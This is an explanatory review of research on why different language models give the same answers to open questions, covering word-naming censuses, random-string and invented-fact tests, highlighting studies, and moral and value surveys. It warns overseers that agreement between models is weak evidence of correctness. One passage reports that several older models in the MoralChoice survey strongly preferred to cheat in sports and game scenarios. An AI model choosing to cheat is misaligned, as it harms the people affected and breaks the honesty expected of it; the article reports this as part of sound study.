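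This comparison is rough, as Parikh acknowledges. The students wrote lists, and each student counts once, while each model counts up to eight times. The difference remained when each model had a single vote. In the 14 categories where this was possible, the most common answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The students were also alike in ways that the models weren't. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers. A more varied group of people would probably have given more varied answers, so the census may understate the difference.

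### Wording and reasoning

A small change of wording can greatly change the match rate. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, the answers were 30% diamond, 27% sapphire, 21% ruby and 14% emerald. When the request was for "a precious stone", the wording the psychologists had used, 88% of the answers were diamond, though diamond is an equally good answer to both requests. Two answers drawn at random would match about 23% of the time in the first case and at least 77% in the second. The second run used an earlier panel of 44 models, which could explain some of the gap but hardly most of it.

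Asking for something unusual made the answers more varied, but less than one might expect. The 44 models named 4 different fruits when Parikh asked for a fruit and 12 when the request was for an unusual one. But 44% of the responses to the second request were durian and 34% were rambutan, so models seem to have default answers for unusual fruits too.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users can switch this off in 25 of the models in the census, and 22 of those gave more conventional answers with reasoning on. Average surprisal was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without. On a factual question, a rise in agreement after reasoning could mean that more models had worked out the answer. These questions had no single right answer, so the reasoning only made the models more alike. An overseer who sees agreement rise when models think for longer therefore can't assume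 that they are getting closer to the truth.

### Where in training the agreement appears

Some developers publish copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. Parikh put all 96 requests to the copies of three such models, 20 times each, and scored their answers against those of the 105. In post-training, all three models had gone through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. The table gives their surprisal in bits, so lower numbers mean more conventional answers.

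| Model | Pretraining only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

In each case most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. Some of that change is only the model learning to answer at all, so Parikh also looked at the probabilities the models assign to answers. For each category, Parikh took the handful of answers most popular among the 105 models and checked which of them each pretrained model gave the highest probability. In 56% to 68% of categories, this was the most popular answer overall, against 17% expected by chance, and fine-tuning didn't raise that share. The preference for "oak" was largely present before fine-tuning, which seems to have made the models give that answer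 more consistently.

The pretrained OLMo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts at picking a word. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%, but its share fell to 7% and then 2% in the later stages. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of those examples feature an imaginary tool that returns random words, and it returned "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. The model may have learned the answer from these tool examples, but Parikh hasn't shown that it did, and the two smaller models never produced the word at any stage.

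Post-training can also make answers less conventional. Two DeepSeek models that share a pretrained base scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits, and the later model gave the more unusual answers.

### Random strings and made-up facts

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models a task in which no answer could be better than another. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each string to the models and told them to choose A, B, C or D.

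The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models match only as often as expected by chance, given how often each uses each letter, and 1 when they always match. The highest value for any pair was about 0.35. For two models that use all four letters equally often, that means choosing the same answer about 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The pattern was similar whether the models gave their most probable answer or sampled at random.

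Kappa already corrects for both models favouring the same letter, so the remaining agreement means that the same strings tended to lead both models to the same letters. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to biases that come from the models' similar designs and training. The cause could also be simpler, such as both models choosing C when the string contains a C. Shared knowledge can't be the reason, because there was no right answer to know.

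The rest of their paper is about questions that do have answers. They collected 25 answers from each model to yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, common sense, expert subjects and future events, and combined them in five ways, including a majority vote and a vote weighted by confidence. No method consistently beat a single answer. On 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended, every method did about as well as guessing. The models were much better at predicting how the others would vote than at telling whether an answer was true. These results may not carry over to the strongest systems, because there were only 35 expert questions and all the models were open-weight. But when an overseer asks a model how confident it is, the reply may partly reflect the model's prediction of how many others would agree.

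Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, tested models with questions about things that don't exist. Thirteen models, all now long superseded, invented concepts in 17 academic subjects and wrote four-option questions about them, marking one option as correct. One question asks which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the sacred texts of the Zorban faith, and the options include an eclipse of the twin moons and the rising of a blue comet. Other models then answered, seeing only the questions and their options.

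The models matched the question writer's choice 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In a second version, the writer first wrote a textbook paragraph about the invented concept and based the question on that paragraph. The answering models never saw the paragraph, but they matched the writer's choice 86% of the time.

Much of this probably comes from the way models write test questions. In the second version, the "correct" option was usually the longest. Three of the researchers tried 340 of the questions and did much worse than the models. They also did better on the second version, though they couldn't tell which questions came from it. Neither choosing the longest option nor choosing the one a model rated as the most probable text was enough to explain the models' scores. The models must have used subtler signs of what a right answer looks like, and three AI researchers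 are too few to show whether practised quiz-takers could do the same.

These questions have a right response, which is that there is no Zorban faith. This makes them more like the question about Einstein's second Nobel Prize than a request to name a tree, and two models that choose the same comet have made the same error. Some models refused to answer many of the questions in the first version. Almost all of these refusals disappeared in the second version, where the models agreed most.

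### Which sentences matter

All the tasks so far are artificial, but Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, studied a more ordinary one, picking out the important sentences in a document. They used 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made for their own purposes while reading 120 web pages. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences of the same pages by importance and kept the top fifth of each ranking.

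In a typical document of 70 sentences, that means choosing 14. On average, two readers shared 4.1 of their 14 sentences, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7. Two people choosing at random would share 2.8.

Blind choice is too easy a baseline, because any two people who favour long sentences near the top of a page will choose some of the same ones. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore replaced each chosen sentence with a random one of similar length and position, and calculated how much the new sets would overlap. The two models would still have shared 5.9 sentences and the two readers 3.5. Length and position thus leave 2.8 sentences of agreement unexplained for the models and 0.6 for the readers. Measured against blind choice, the models' excess would have been 5.9 sentences, about twice as much.

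Two earlier versions of this baseline contained errors, and one of them made some simple sentence-picking formulas seem to agree with each other more than readers do. The researchers noticed the problem because a formula that just took the opening sentences showed excess agreement with random selections, when it should have shown none.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are also an unusually similar pair. Their excess agreement was about five times the readers', while the median pair of models had 2.3 times and pairs of small models were at about the human level. The procedure also raised the models' agreement relative to the readers', because each model's 14 sentences were its top choices, while a reader who had highlighted more than 14 was represented by a random 14 of them. Treating the models the same way halved the gap between the two leading models and the readers.

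The models were instructed to look for importance and the readers had no instructions, a difference that can't be removed from the comparison. People given the same instructions might have agreed more. Still, no model agreed with the readers detectably more than the readers agreed with one another, so the models' extra agreement with one another didn't come from being better at identifying what readers find worth marking.

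### Longer answers and the Artificial Hivemind

Exact matching doesn't work for poems or advertising copy, since two texts can express the same idea in different words. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured similarity with embeddings instead, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists and is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction.

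Researchers took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They asked three people about each request, and for 89% of the requests, a majority said there were several valid answers. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

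The similarity scores varied little with how open a request was. The average was 0.80 for requests that at least one of the three people thought had more than twenty reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the others.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to using answers to unrelated requests as the baseline. Two answers to the same request, whoever wrote them, share a topic, vocabulary and format, so they will look far more alike than a blurb for a new religion and a paragraph about oxygen. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that use different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

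They built this baseline from the original study's own data, once by having a model label the idea in each answer and once by grouping the embeddings. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% of them scored above 0.8 by the first method and 32% by the second. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers contain the same idea, though Jiang and colleagues had treated such scores as a sign that models were converging.

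Some of the effect remains, since 61.2% of pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But the 61.2% comes from a test of how much each model repeated itself, so the remaining effect is better evidence of repetition within a model than of agreement between models.

In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues had reported that answers to "Write a metaphor about time" fell into two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the comparisons in 2,150 of the original answers, and found that 90% included a river and only 3% involved weaving. The answers had one dominant idea and many rare ones. This refutes the two-cluster description, but it makes the models look more alike on this request. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics the critics tried.

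They also asked for more originality, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise. The result for unusual fruits was similar but stronger.

Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings of the models' answers but no answers written by people. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a hundred people might well write about rivers too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but left them out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

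### What counts as more agreement than expected

Whether models agree more than expected can depend on the baseline chosen. Two of the models' answers to "Name a tree" match at least 90% of the time. The expected rate would be 1% if a hundred familiar trees were equally likely, but if the models answered like the American students, they would match on "oak" alone about 10% of the time.

Now suppose that each model says "oak" 95% of the time, independently of the others. The expected rate of agreement is then 90%, and there is no excess agreement. Cohen's kappa uses this kind of baseline, so over repeated requests for a tree, it would give two such models a score of about 0, even though they nearly always give the same answer.

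Comparing models with people shows whether the models vary less than people do, while comparing them with their own habits shows whether one model's answer on a particular occasion helps predict the other's. A kappa of 0 doesn't prove that the models provide independent evidence, because they may have acquired the same habit from the same source.

| Study | Baseline | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
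| Parikh | Word frequency, and people's first answers | Lists written by American undergraduates |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, random strings | How often each model uses each letter | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Guessing among four options | Three AI researchers |
| Nakayashiki and Watanabe | Sentences of similar length and position | Readers' own highlights |
| Jiang and colleagues | Answers to unrelated requests | None for the answers |
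| Schaeffer and colleagues | Different ideas in answer to the same request | None |

Models fairly clearly agree a great deal on open choices, and they probably agree more than people do. How much more is uncertain, because only the census and the highlighting study compare models with more than a handful of people, and in both the people had a different task from the models.

### An acceptable answer and a confirmed one

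"Oak" is a good answer for a teacher who needs an example of a tree, even though another model would have given the same one. Jiang and colleagues worry that human writing and thinking will become more uniform if millions of people get the same ideas from their chatbots. That would be a real harm, but it would occur even if nobody compared two models.

An overseer could mistake agreement between models for evidence that their answer is the best one. The mistake is obvious when two models asked to name a tree both say "oak", but it's easy to make with more serious choices. An editor might ask two models for the key sentences of a report, find that they share nine out of fourteen, and cut the rest with some confidence. In the highlighting study, two leading models agreed about that much, yet neither was detectably better than an ordinary reader at predicting what another reader would mark.

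As with "tamarack", agreement is still some evidence that an answer is valid. Phi-4 gave the most answers that no other model gave, and Parikh checked 22 of them by hand. Fifteen were valid, such as "chrysanthemum", but most of the other seven were in the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Answers that only one model gives are therefore worth checking.

Among valid answers, rarity is a poor guide to quality. Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times Parikh asked it for a cheese, while the usual answer was cheddar. An overseer who treats disagreement as a warning sign would flag each of these valid answers.

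## How culture, wording and training produce a shared answer

Two models can give the same answer because they learned from similar text, because the question left them little room to differ, or because their developers trained them in similar ways. An overseer can't tell from a single match which of these causes produced it. Researchers can partly separate them by changing one while holding the others fixed.

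### Culture

Developers train most models on overlapping collections of web text, much of it in English. If that text mostly expresses the moral views of a few societies, the models will tend to share those views, whether or not the views are right. Researchers can investigate this by asking a model the same moral question in several languages and comparing its answers with the judgements of speakers of those languages.

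In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models mostly had to judge whether an action was permissible. The researchers used four sets of questions. Three came with human judgements, two from English speakers and one from Chinese speakers, and the researchers translated these sets into the other languages. For the fourth, UniMoral, people had written and judged scenarios separately in each language.

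The models matched the English speakers' judgements best when asked in English. But they matched the Chinese speakers' judgements best when asked in Russian, scoring 0.51 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. On UniMoral, which compared the models with each community's own judgements, they scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

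The researchers also counted how often a model changed its verdict when only the language changed. On the questions from English speakers, verdicts differed 18% of the time between English and Spanish and 21% between English and Chinese. If the origin of the answer key explained these differences, the Chinese questions should have produced a different pattern, centred on Chinese. On those questions, verdicts did differ least between Chinese and English (18%), but the rates for English and Spanish (20%) and Chinese and Spanish (21%) were only slightly higher.

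Differences in skill probably explain part of the gap between languages. A score of 0.32 is worse than a model would normally get by guessing between two options, and in the paper's worked example the Hindi reply contained no readable verdict. The UniMoral scenarios also differ from language to language, so the English ones may have been easier.

The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had one model score how much each of ten ethical theories influenced another's explanations. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on overall welfare, came first in every language except Hindi, where the ethics of duties and rules did. They conclude that changing the language doesn't make a model adopt the morality of its speakers. The prompts may have contributed to utilitarianism's lead, since the template for one set of questions described the model as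 an expert in utilitarian ethics.

Other researchers have asked models to answer on behalf of particular countries. What people in Japan value is a factual question, which researchers can answer at least roughly with surveys. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' portrayals of different countries with real data on six dimensions of culture. The portrayals clustered near the middle of almost every scale and were quite unlike the real countries. Two models might therefore agree about Japan only because both describe something like a global average.

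Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models of 2024 to answer 180 survey questions as people from 15 countries would, and got erratic answers. Even with an optimised prompt, the average gap between the models' answers and people's answers was almost twice the average gap between countries. This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, but the two may be compatible, because erratic answers to single questions tend to average out near the middle of a scale.

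Training on the same text doesn't fully explain why models give the same answer to a moral question, because that text contains many answers. English-language writing, for example, includes every common opinion about eating meat, often within a single comment thread.

### Wording

The way an overseer asks a question can remove differences between models by ruling out answers that some of them would have given. Suppose that 40% of models answer a moral question with "it depends", 30% with "yes" and 20% with "no", while 10% reject the question. Two models picked at random would then give the same response 30% of the time.

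The overseer now allows only "yes" or "no", to make the answers easier to compare. If the models that had not chosen either answer split in the same proportions as those that had, the answers become 60% "yes" and 40% "no", and the match rate rises to 52%. If they all default to "yes", it rises to 68%. Neither increase provides new information about the moral question.

A question can also exclude answers by taking something for granted. "Whose life should doctors save first, the American's or the Nigerian's?" leaves no room for the view that nationality shouldn't matter. Using questions that forced a choice, Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues later had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time. On a four-point scale without a neutral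 option, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option every time.

They conclude that such preferences result largely from how researchers ask for them. The experiment doesn't rule out that the forced choice revealed a real bias, which the neutral option concealed. But it shows that an overseer could get either result by choosing the scale, and that a neutral option can create agreement as easily as a forced choice can. Two models that both choose "no preference" every time agree perfectly, even if they would choose different countries if forced to.

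The order and format of the answer options matter as well. Khan and colleagues took the 180 survey questions and either reversed the answer scale, so it began with "not at all important" instead of "very important", or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers further than a typical country's answers differ from the average across countries.

In another test, the five models rated pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models were asked to give reasons before rating the letters, their preferences for some of these values changed, most of all for long-term versus short-term thinking.

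Researchers have since become more careful with surveys. Farid and colleagues gave their models several phrasings of a standard questionnaire about moral values and averaged the answers. They still reported the results only in an appendix, because a model's direct answers to such questionnaires may not reflect stable values.

These experiments isolate the effect of wording well, because the model and the substance of the question stay the same. But Khan and colleagues measured how much each model's answers shifted, not whether different models' answers shifted together. If all models lean towards the first option, they will agree with each other in both orders, but their shared answer will change when the order is reversed. If their biases differ, changing the order could reduce agreement.

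The gemstone example is more direct evidence about agreement between models. Parikh found that models gave the same answer far more often, mostly diamond, when asked for "a precious stone". Neither wording excluded any gems, so the wording alone can't explain the preference for diamond. The models must already have associated "precious stone" more strongly with diamond than with other gems.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

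*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the people who rate answers for preference training tend to favour familiar text, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. The idea draws on older psychological findings that people like things more after seeing them often, and find a statement more believable when it is easy to read.

To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which raters had scored correctness and helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had equal correctness scores. They measured how typical each answer's text was by its probability under a pretrained model. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. But typical text may also be clearer, in which case the raters were partly rewarding clarity.

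Zhang and colleagues model the reward for an answer, leaving aside random noise, as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the pretrained model)

where α is the strength of the typicality bias. They estimated it at about 0.6. Preference training also penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour, and a number β sets the strength of this penalty. If several answers have the same true quality, the model does best overall by giving each one with a probability proportional to

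(probability under the pretrained model)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any typicality bias raises γ above 1, which increases the shares of the most common answers and reduces the shares of the rest. If there is no bias, γ is 1 and the answers keep their original shares.

Suppose a pretrained model answers "oak" 50% of the time, "maple" 30% and "pine" 20%, and γ is 4. Raising each share to the fourth power and rescaling gives 87% "oak", 11% "maple" and 2% "pine". Two models with these shares match 76% of the time, up from 38% before training. A rater's slight preference for the usual answer is enough to break the tie, even if the rater doesn't believe "oak" is the better answer.

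This process only increases agreement between models that already have similar leanings. If the second model had started with "maple" at 50% and "oak" at 30%, the same training would have reduced the match rate from 34% to 19%. So typicality bias alone can't explain why different companies' models agree. Their pretrained models must also favour the same answers.

It also cannot explain the loss of variety that happens before preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. On their scale, variety roughly halved at each stage, from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which used no preference data, and then to 10.8% after preference training.

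The rarer answers don't disappear from the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several poems at once, each with its probability, variety stayed at around 30% even after preference training. In another test, models kept naming California and Texas when asked directly for a US state. When asked for states with their probabilities, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text.

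### What fine-tuning adds

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) investigated whether supervised fine-tuning creates a model's favourite answers or brings out ones it already had. They fine-tuned a small pretrained Llama model on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none involved time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, the five topics they planned to test. The fine-tuned model still had a clear favourite comparison for every topic except hope.

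They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When this was the metaphor the model already favoured, its share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it was an unlikely one, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it and still compared time to a river in 48% of answers.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify favourites but not introduce them. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because the model learned the unlikely comparison when the example appeared five to seven times. Commercial developers may use millions of fine-tuning examples, so an unusual phrase could easily appear that often.

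They also tested three pretrained models without fine-tuning. Asked plainly for a metaphor about time, Llama gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. With the same prompt, OLMo 3 gave a thief in 85% of its answers and Qwen3 did so in 76%. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

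Models from different developers can share favourites before any post-training, though not on every topic. This doesn't prove that the favourites come from human writing. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have converged more readily because its pretraining text contained more chatbot-style material. If so, some of its habits could come from earlier chatbots.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in answers to requests for random numbers. They used up to 100 openings for the model's reply, from "Beep boop!" to "According to my calculations", and collected 2,000 numbers for each. Before fine-tuning, the distribution of answers depended heavily on the opening. One led mostly to the digit 7 and another mostly to 1.

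After supervised fine-tuning, every opening led to nearly the same spread of answers, which resembled the spread the pretrained model had produced after one of the openings. Preference training and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated the answers further on the same favourites. This held on average across 15 tasks and two model families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. For numbers between 1 and 500, however, the later stages didn't concentrate the answers as expected.

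Samanta and colleagues also report that a distribution of answers from one family's pretrained model predicts how the other family's models answer after fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that the favourite answers come from the task and the data, not from the particular model. But they found that distribution by searching for the one closest to the other family's fine-tuned answers, so they didn't predict those answers in advance. The two families also aren't fully independent, since the OLMo 2 model that Farid and colleagues studied was trained on Tülu 3's post-training data.

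Fine-tuning doesn't always make answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out more varied than the data they are supposed to imitate, and that fine-tuning can bring models closer to the data's level of variety whether they start above or below it. If developers fine-tuned on more varied examples, their models might agree less. Fortier and colleagues are more pessimistic about this remedy, but they changed only a few examples at a time.

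### Developers' rules on contested questions

Developers also decide how their models should respond to contested questions. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should present the main views on a controversial topic fairly. On moral questions, they should generally give context, such as laws and cultural norms, without taking a side. But they should say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

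Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has similar rules. Claude should give balanced information when reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, and it should generally not volunteer opinions on heated political issues. If asked directly, it may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. Under both documents, the models should not treat well-established facts as matters of opinion.

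Suppose an overseer asks a model from each company whether abortion is wrong. If both models follow their rules, they will describe the main positions without endorsing one, and the overseer will record a match. The answers match because two American companies with customers on both sides of the dispute made similar choices. The match isn't evidence that abortion is morally neutral or that the question has no right answer.

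If the overseer then insists on "yes" or "no", the models can't give a balanced answer, and any leaning they acquired elsewhere in training may decide which one they choose. Something like this could explain why GPT-4o chose "no preference" whenever it could and favoured some countries when it couldn't. This is only a guess, because Khan and colleagues didn't investigate where the neutral answers came from.

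### How far the evidence separates the causes

The evidence is strongest for the effect of wording, because researchers can change a few words and ask the same model again. Asking in another language is a less clean test, since it also changes how well the model understands the question.

The evidence about training is also fairly good. For example, the two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census share a base model, so the gap between them must come from later training. It is harder to tell which part of that training caused the gap, because successive stages use different data and methods, and sometimes different system prompts (standing instructions). *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested two stages of an OLMo 3 model with each other's system prompts and found that the prompt alone raised the share of the most common answer by about 4 percentage points.

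The evidence that cultural text influences models' answers is only correlational. Farid and colleagues searched the training data of an OLMo 2 model, trained mainly on English, for phrases from the model's answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers belonged to matching passages. Among matching documents with a web address, about 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese and 85% of those for Spanish answers were in Spanish.

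The model therefore wasn't just translating passages from English websites. But a matching phrase doesn't show that a document influenced the verdict, and a model can learn a moral outlook from text it never repeats. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models on text from different cultures and compare their moral answers.

There is even less evidence about the developers' rules. Two models may both give balanced answers because their developers wrote similar rules, because raters liked balanced answers, or because much of their training text is balanced. A developer could find out how much the rules contribute by training the same pretrained model with and without them.

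## What models agree on in moral and political questions

Researchers have tested models on moral questions of very different difficulty, from whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian to whether someone should help a dying parent end their life. They have also compared the verdicts models give, the values they rank highest, how wrong they rate an act, and the reasons they offer. Models that agree on one of these often differ on another, which is largely why some studies report near-perfect agreement and others very little.

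### Clear cases and dilemmas

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models an early survey called MoralChoice. In 687 of its scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as waiting for a pedestrian instead of accelerating into them. In another 680, including the one about the dying parent, neither action was clearly better. The researchers asked about each scenario six ways, with three phrasings and both orders of the options, and averaged the results so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't count as a moral view.

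On the clear scenarios, most models chose the common-sense action. The exceptions were often in sports and games, where at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to cheat. On the ambiguous scenarios, most models had no strong preference, but several large commercial models strongly preferred one action.

Among these, OpenAI's GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2 tended to lean the same way. The correlation between any two of them was at least 0.75, while none had a correlation above 0.28 with any open model in the comparison. All four would refuse to help the parent die, and all four would continue a revolution against an oppressive regime even though it would cost lives.

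Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these four models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases. The open models had been fine-tuned only on academic tasks, which fits this explanation. But the four models were also among the largest in the survey, and Google hadn't disclosed whether PaLM 2 had received preference training. A direct test would compare the same model before and after preference training.

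All of those models are now long out of date. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. All five gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 79 scenarios. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.78 across all 100 scenarios, but only 0.08 on the 21 without a unanimous verdict. Madur notes that moral philosophers already dispute most of these 21.

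The figure of 0.08 makes the models look more divided than they were, because Madur selected 21 scenarios on which they disagreed. When five models disagree on a yes-or-no question, they split either 4–1, with six of the ten possible pairs matching, or 3–2, with four matching. An average of 5.4 pairs matched, so only one model dissented in about 15 of the 21 scenarios.

Across the 100 scenarios, two models agreed about 90% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the mix of questions. Half the scenarios are rewordings or variants of one another, such as the same case with a different nationality, so an easy case can count two or three times. An overseer who applied the 90% figure to a disputed case would expect far too much agreement between two models.

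When the models reasoned before answering, the number of matching pairs on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes models agree more on hard moral questions, because scenarios selected for unusual disagreement tend to show less of it when measured again, and agreement across the full set barely changed.

### From forced choices to a scale of values

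In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another, which its answers to single dilemmas don't show. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a coffee mug, receiving $5,000 or physicists discovering a new particle. They then showed models two events at a time, in both orders, and made them choose the one they preferred.

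They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce the choices. Each event x has an average utility μx and a variance σx², which is larger when the model's choices about that event are less settled. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ[ (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ]

where Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. Suppose the $5,000 has an average utility of 1.2 and the mug 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5 (numbers invented for illustration). The difference is 1 and so is the square root, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose the money 84% of the time. A fitting procedure adjusts all the utilities until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

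No set of utilities fits well if a model often prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed such a cycle.

Each model ends up with a list of utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues compared the lists by cosine similarity, the measure Jiang and colleagues used for texts. The lists became more alike as the models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence.

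There are several reasons not to read this as convergence on contested moral views. Many of the choices aren't moral ones. Almost anyone would take $5,000 over a mug, for example. Weaker models also chose less consistently, and that noise would have made their utilities look less alike even if their underlying preferences were the same. Finally, the similarity comparison covered 21 models from only four developers, with no Claude or Grok model among them. Three of the six most capable were versions of Meta's Llama 3, which presumably share much of their training.

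Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because their pretraining data overlaps. They didn't test this by changing the data or following a model through its stages of training. More capable models may also have had more post-training, so the results fit the explanation from MoralChoice about as well.

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, now uses a related method on newer models. For the *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) make models choose between two people, companies or countries. One question, for example, asks which of two countries they would rather see gain influence. The models include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The dashboard converts their choices into ratings like those of chess players, where an option with a 200-point lead over another is chosen about 76% of the time.

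Phan and colleagues report clear differences in whom the models favour and trust, but the models may still agree with one another, since they could all have the same favourites. The dashboard's data files contain each model's rankings, so anyone can compare two models by calculating a rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the countries in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

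Anyone who does this should also look at the ties. The Center for AI Safety leaves refusals out of the ratings, and its files record a tie when a model refused to choose or changed its choice with the order of the options. Two models could rank countries similarly even if both would answer "no preference" when given that option, as GPT-4o did in Khan and colleagues' test.

### Broad priorities and narrow ones

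*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking agreement among models. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice posted on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions. Every action expressed one of ten broad values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. The researchers counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose actions expressing each value.

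The resulting profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 people who answered a sample of the questions, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

Two models can have the same profile while giving different answers. If one chooses security in the first question and benevolence in the second, and the other does the reverse, they disagree both times but have the same profile. The human profiles were also much noisier than the models', because each person answered about 110 questions. For a value chosen 10% of the time, the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points for a person and about 0.2 for a model that answers all 15,000 questions.

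The average of the 47 human profiles correlated at 0.99 with the average of the models' profiles. The models therefore resemble the average person about as closely as they resemble one another. They may have learned what people typically prefer, or the actions written for some values may have looked more sensible than those written for others, since two language models wrote the actions.

Other comparisons of American and Chinese models also find overlap. In *Divergence or Fusion?*, Ma, Tong and colleagues asked 20 models to rank 25 values. The models generally ranked accuracy and the prevention of harm above pleasure and emotional expression. The two countries' models didn't differ significantly, although a sample of 20 could easily miss a moderate difference. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) describes the overlap more specifically as American values persisting in Chinese models.

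Some models disagree about narrower values. In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a researcher who signs as Tim ranked 3,302 values for each model and found that Claude's ranking was negatively correlated with Grok's. Tim based the rankings on replies to 43,960 chat questions that other researchers had written to make models trade one value off against another. An automated grader had scored how strongly each reply expressed the two values.

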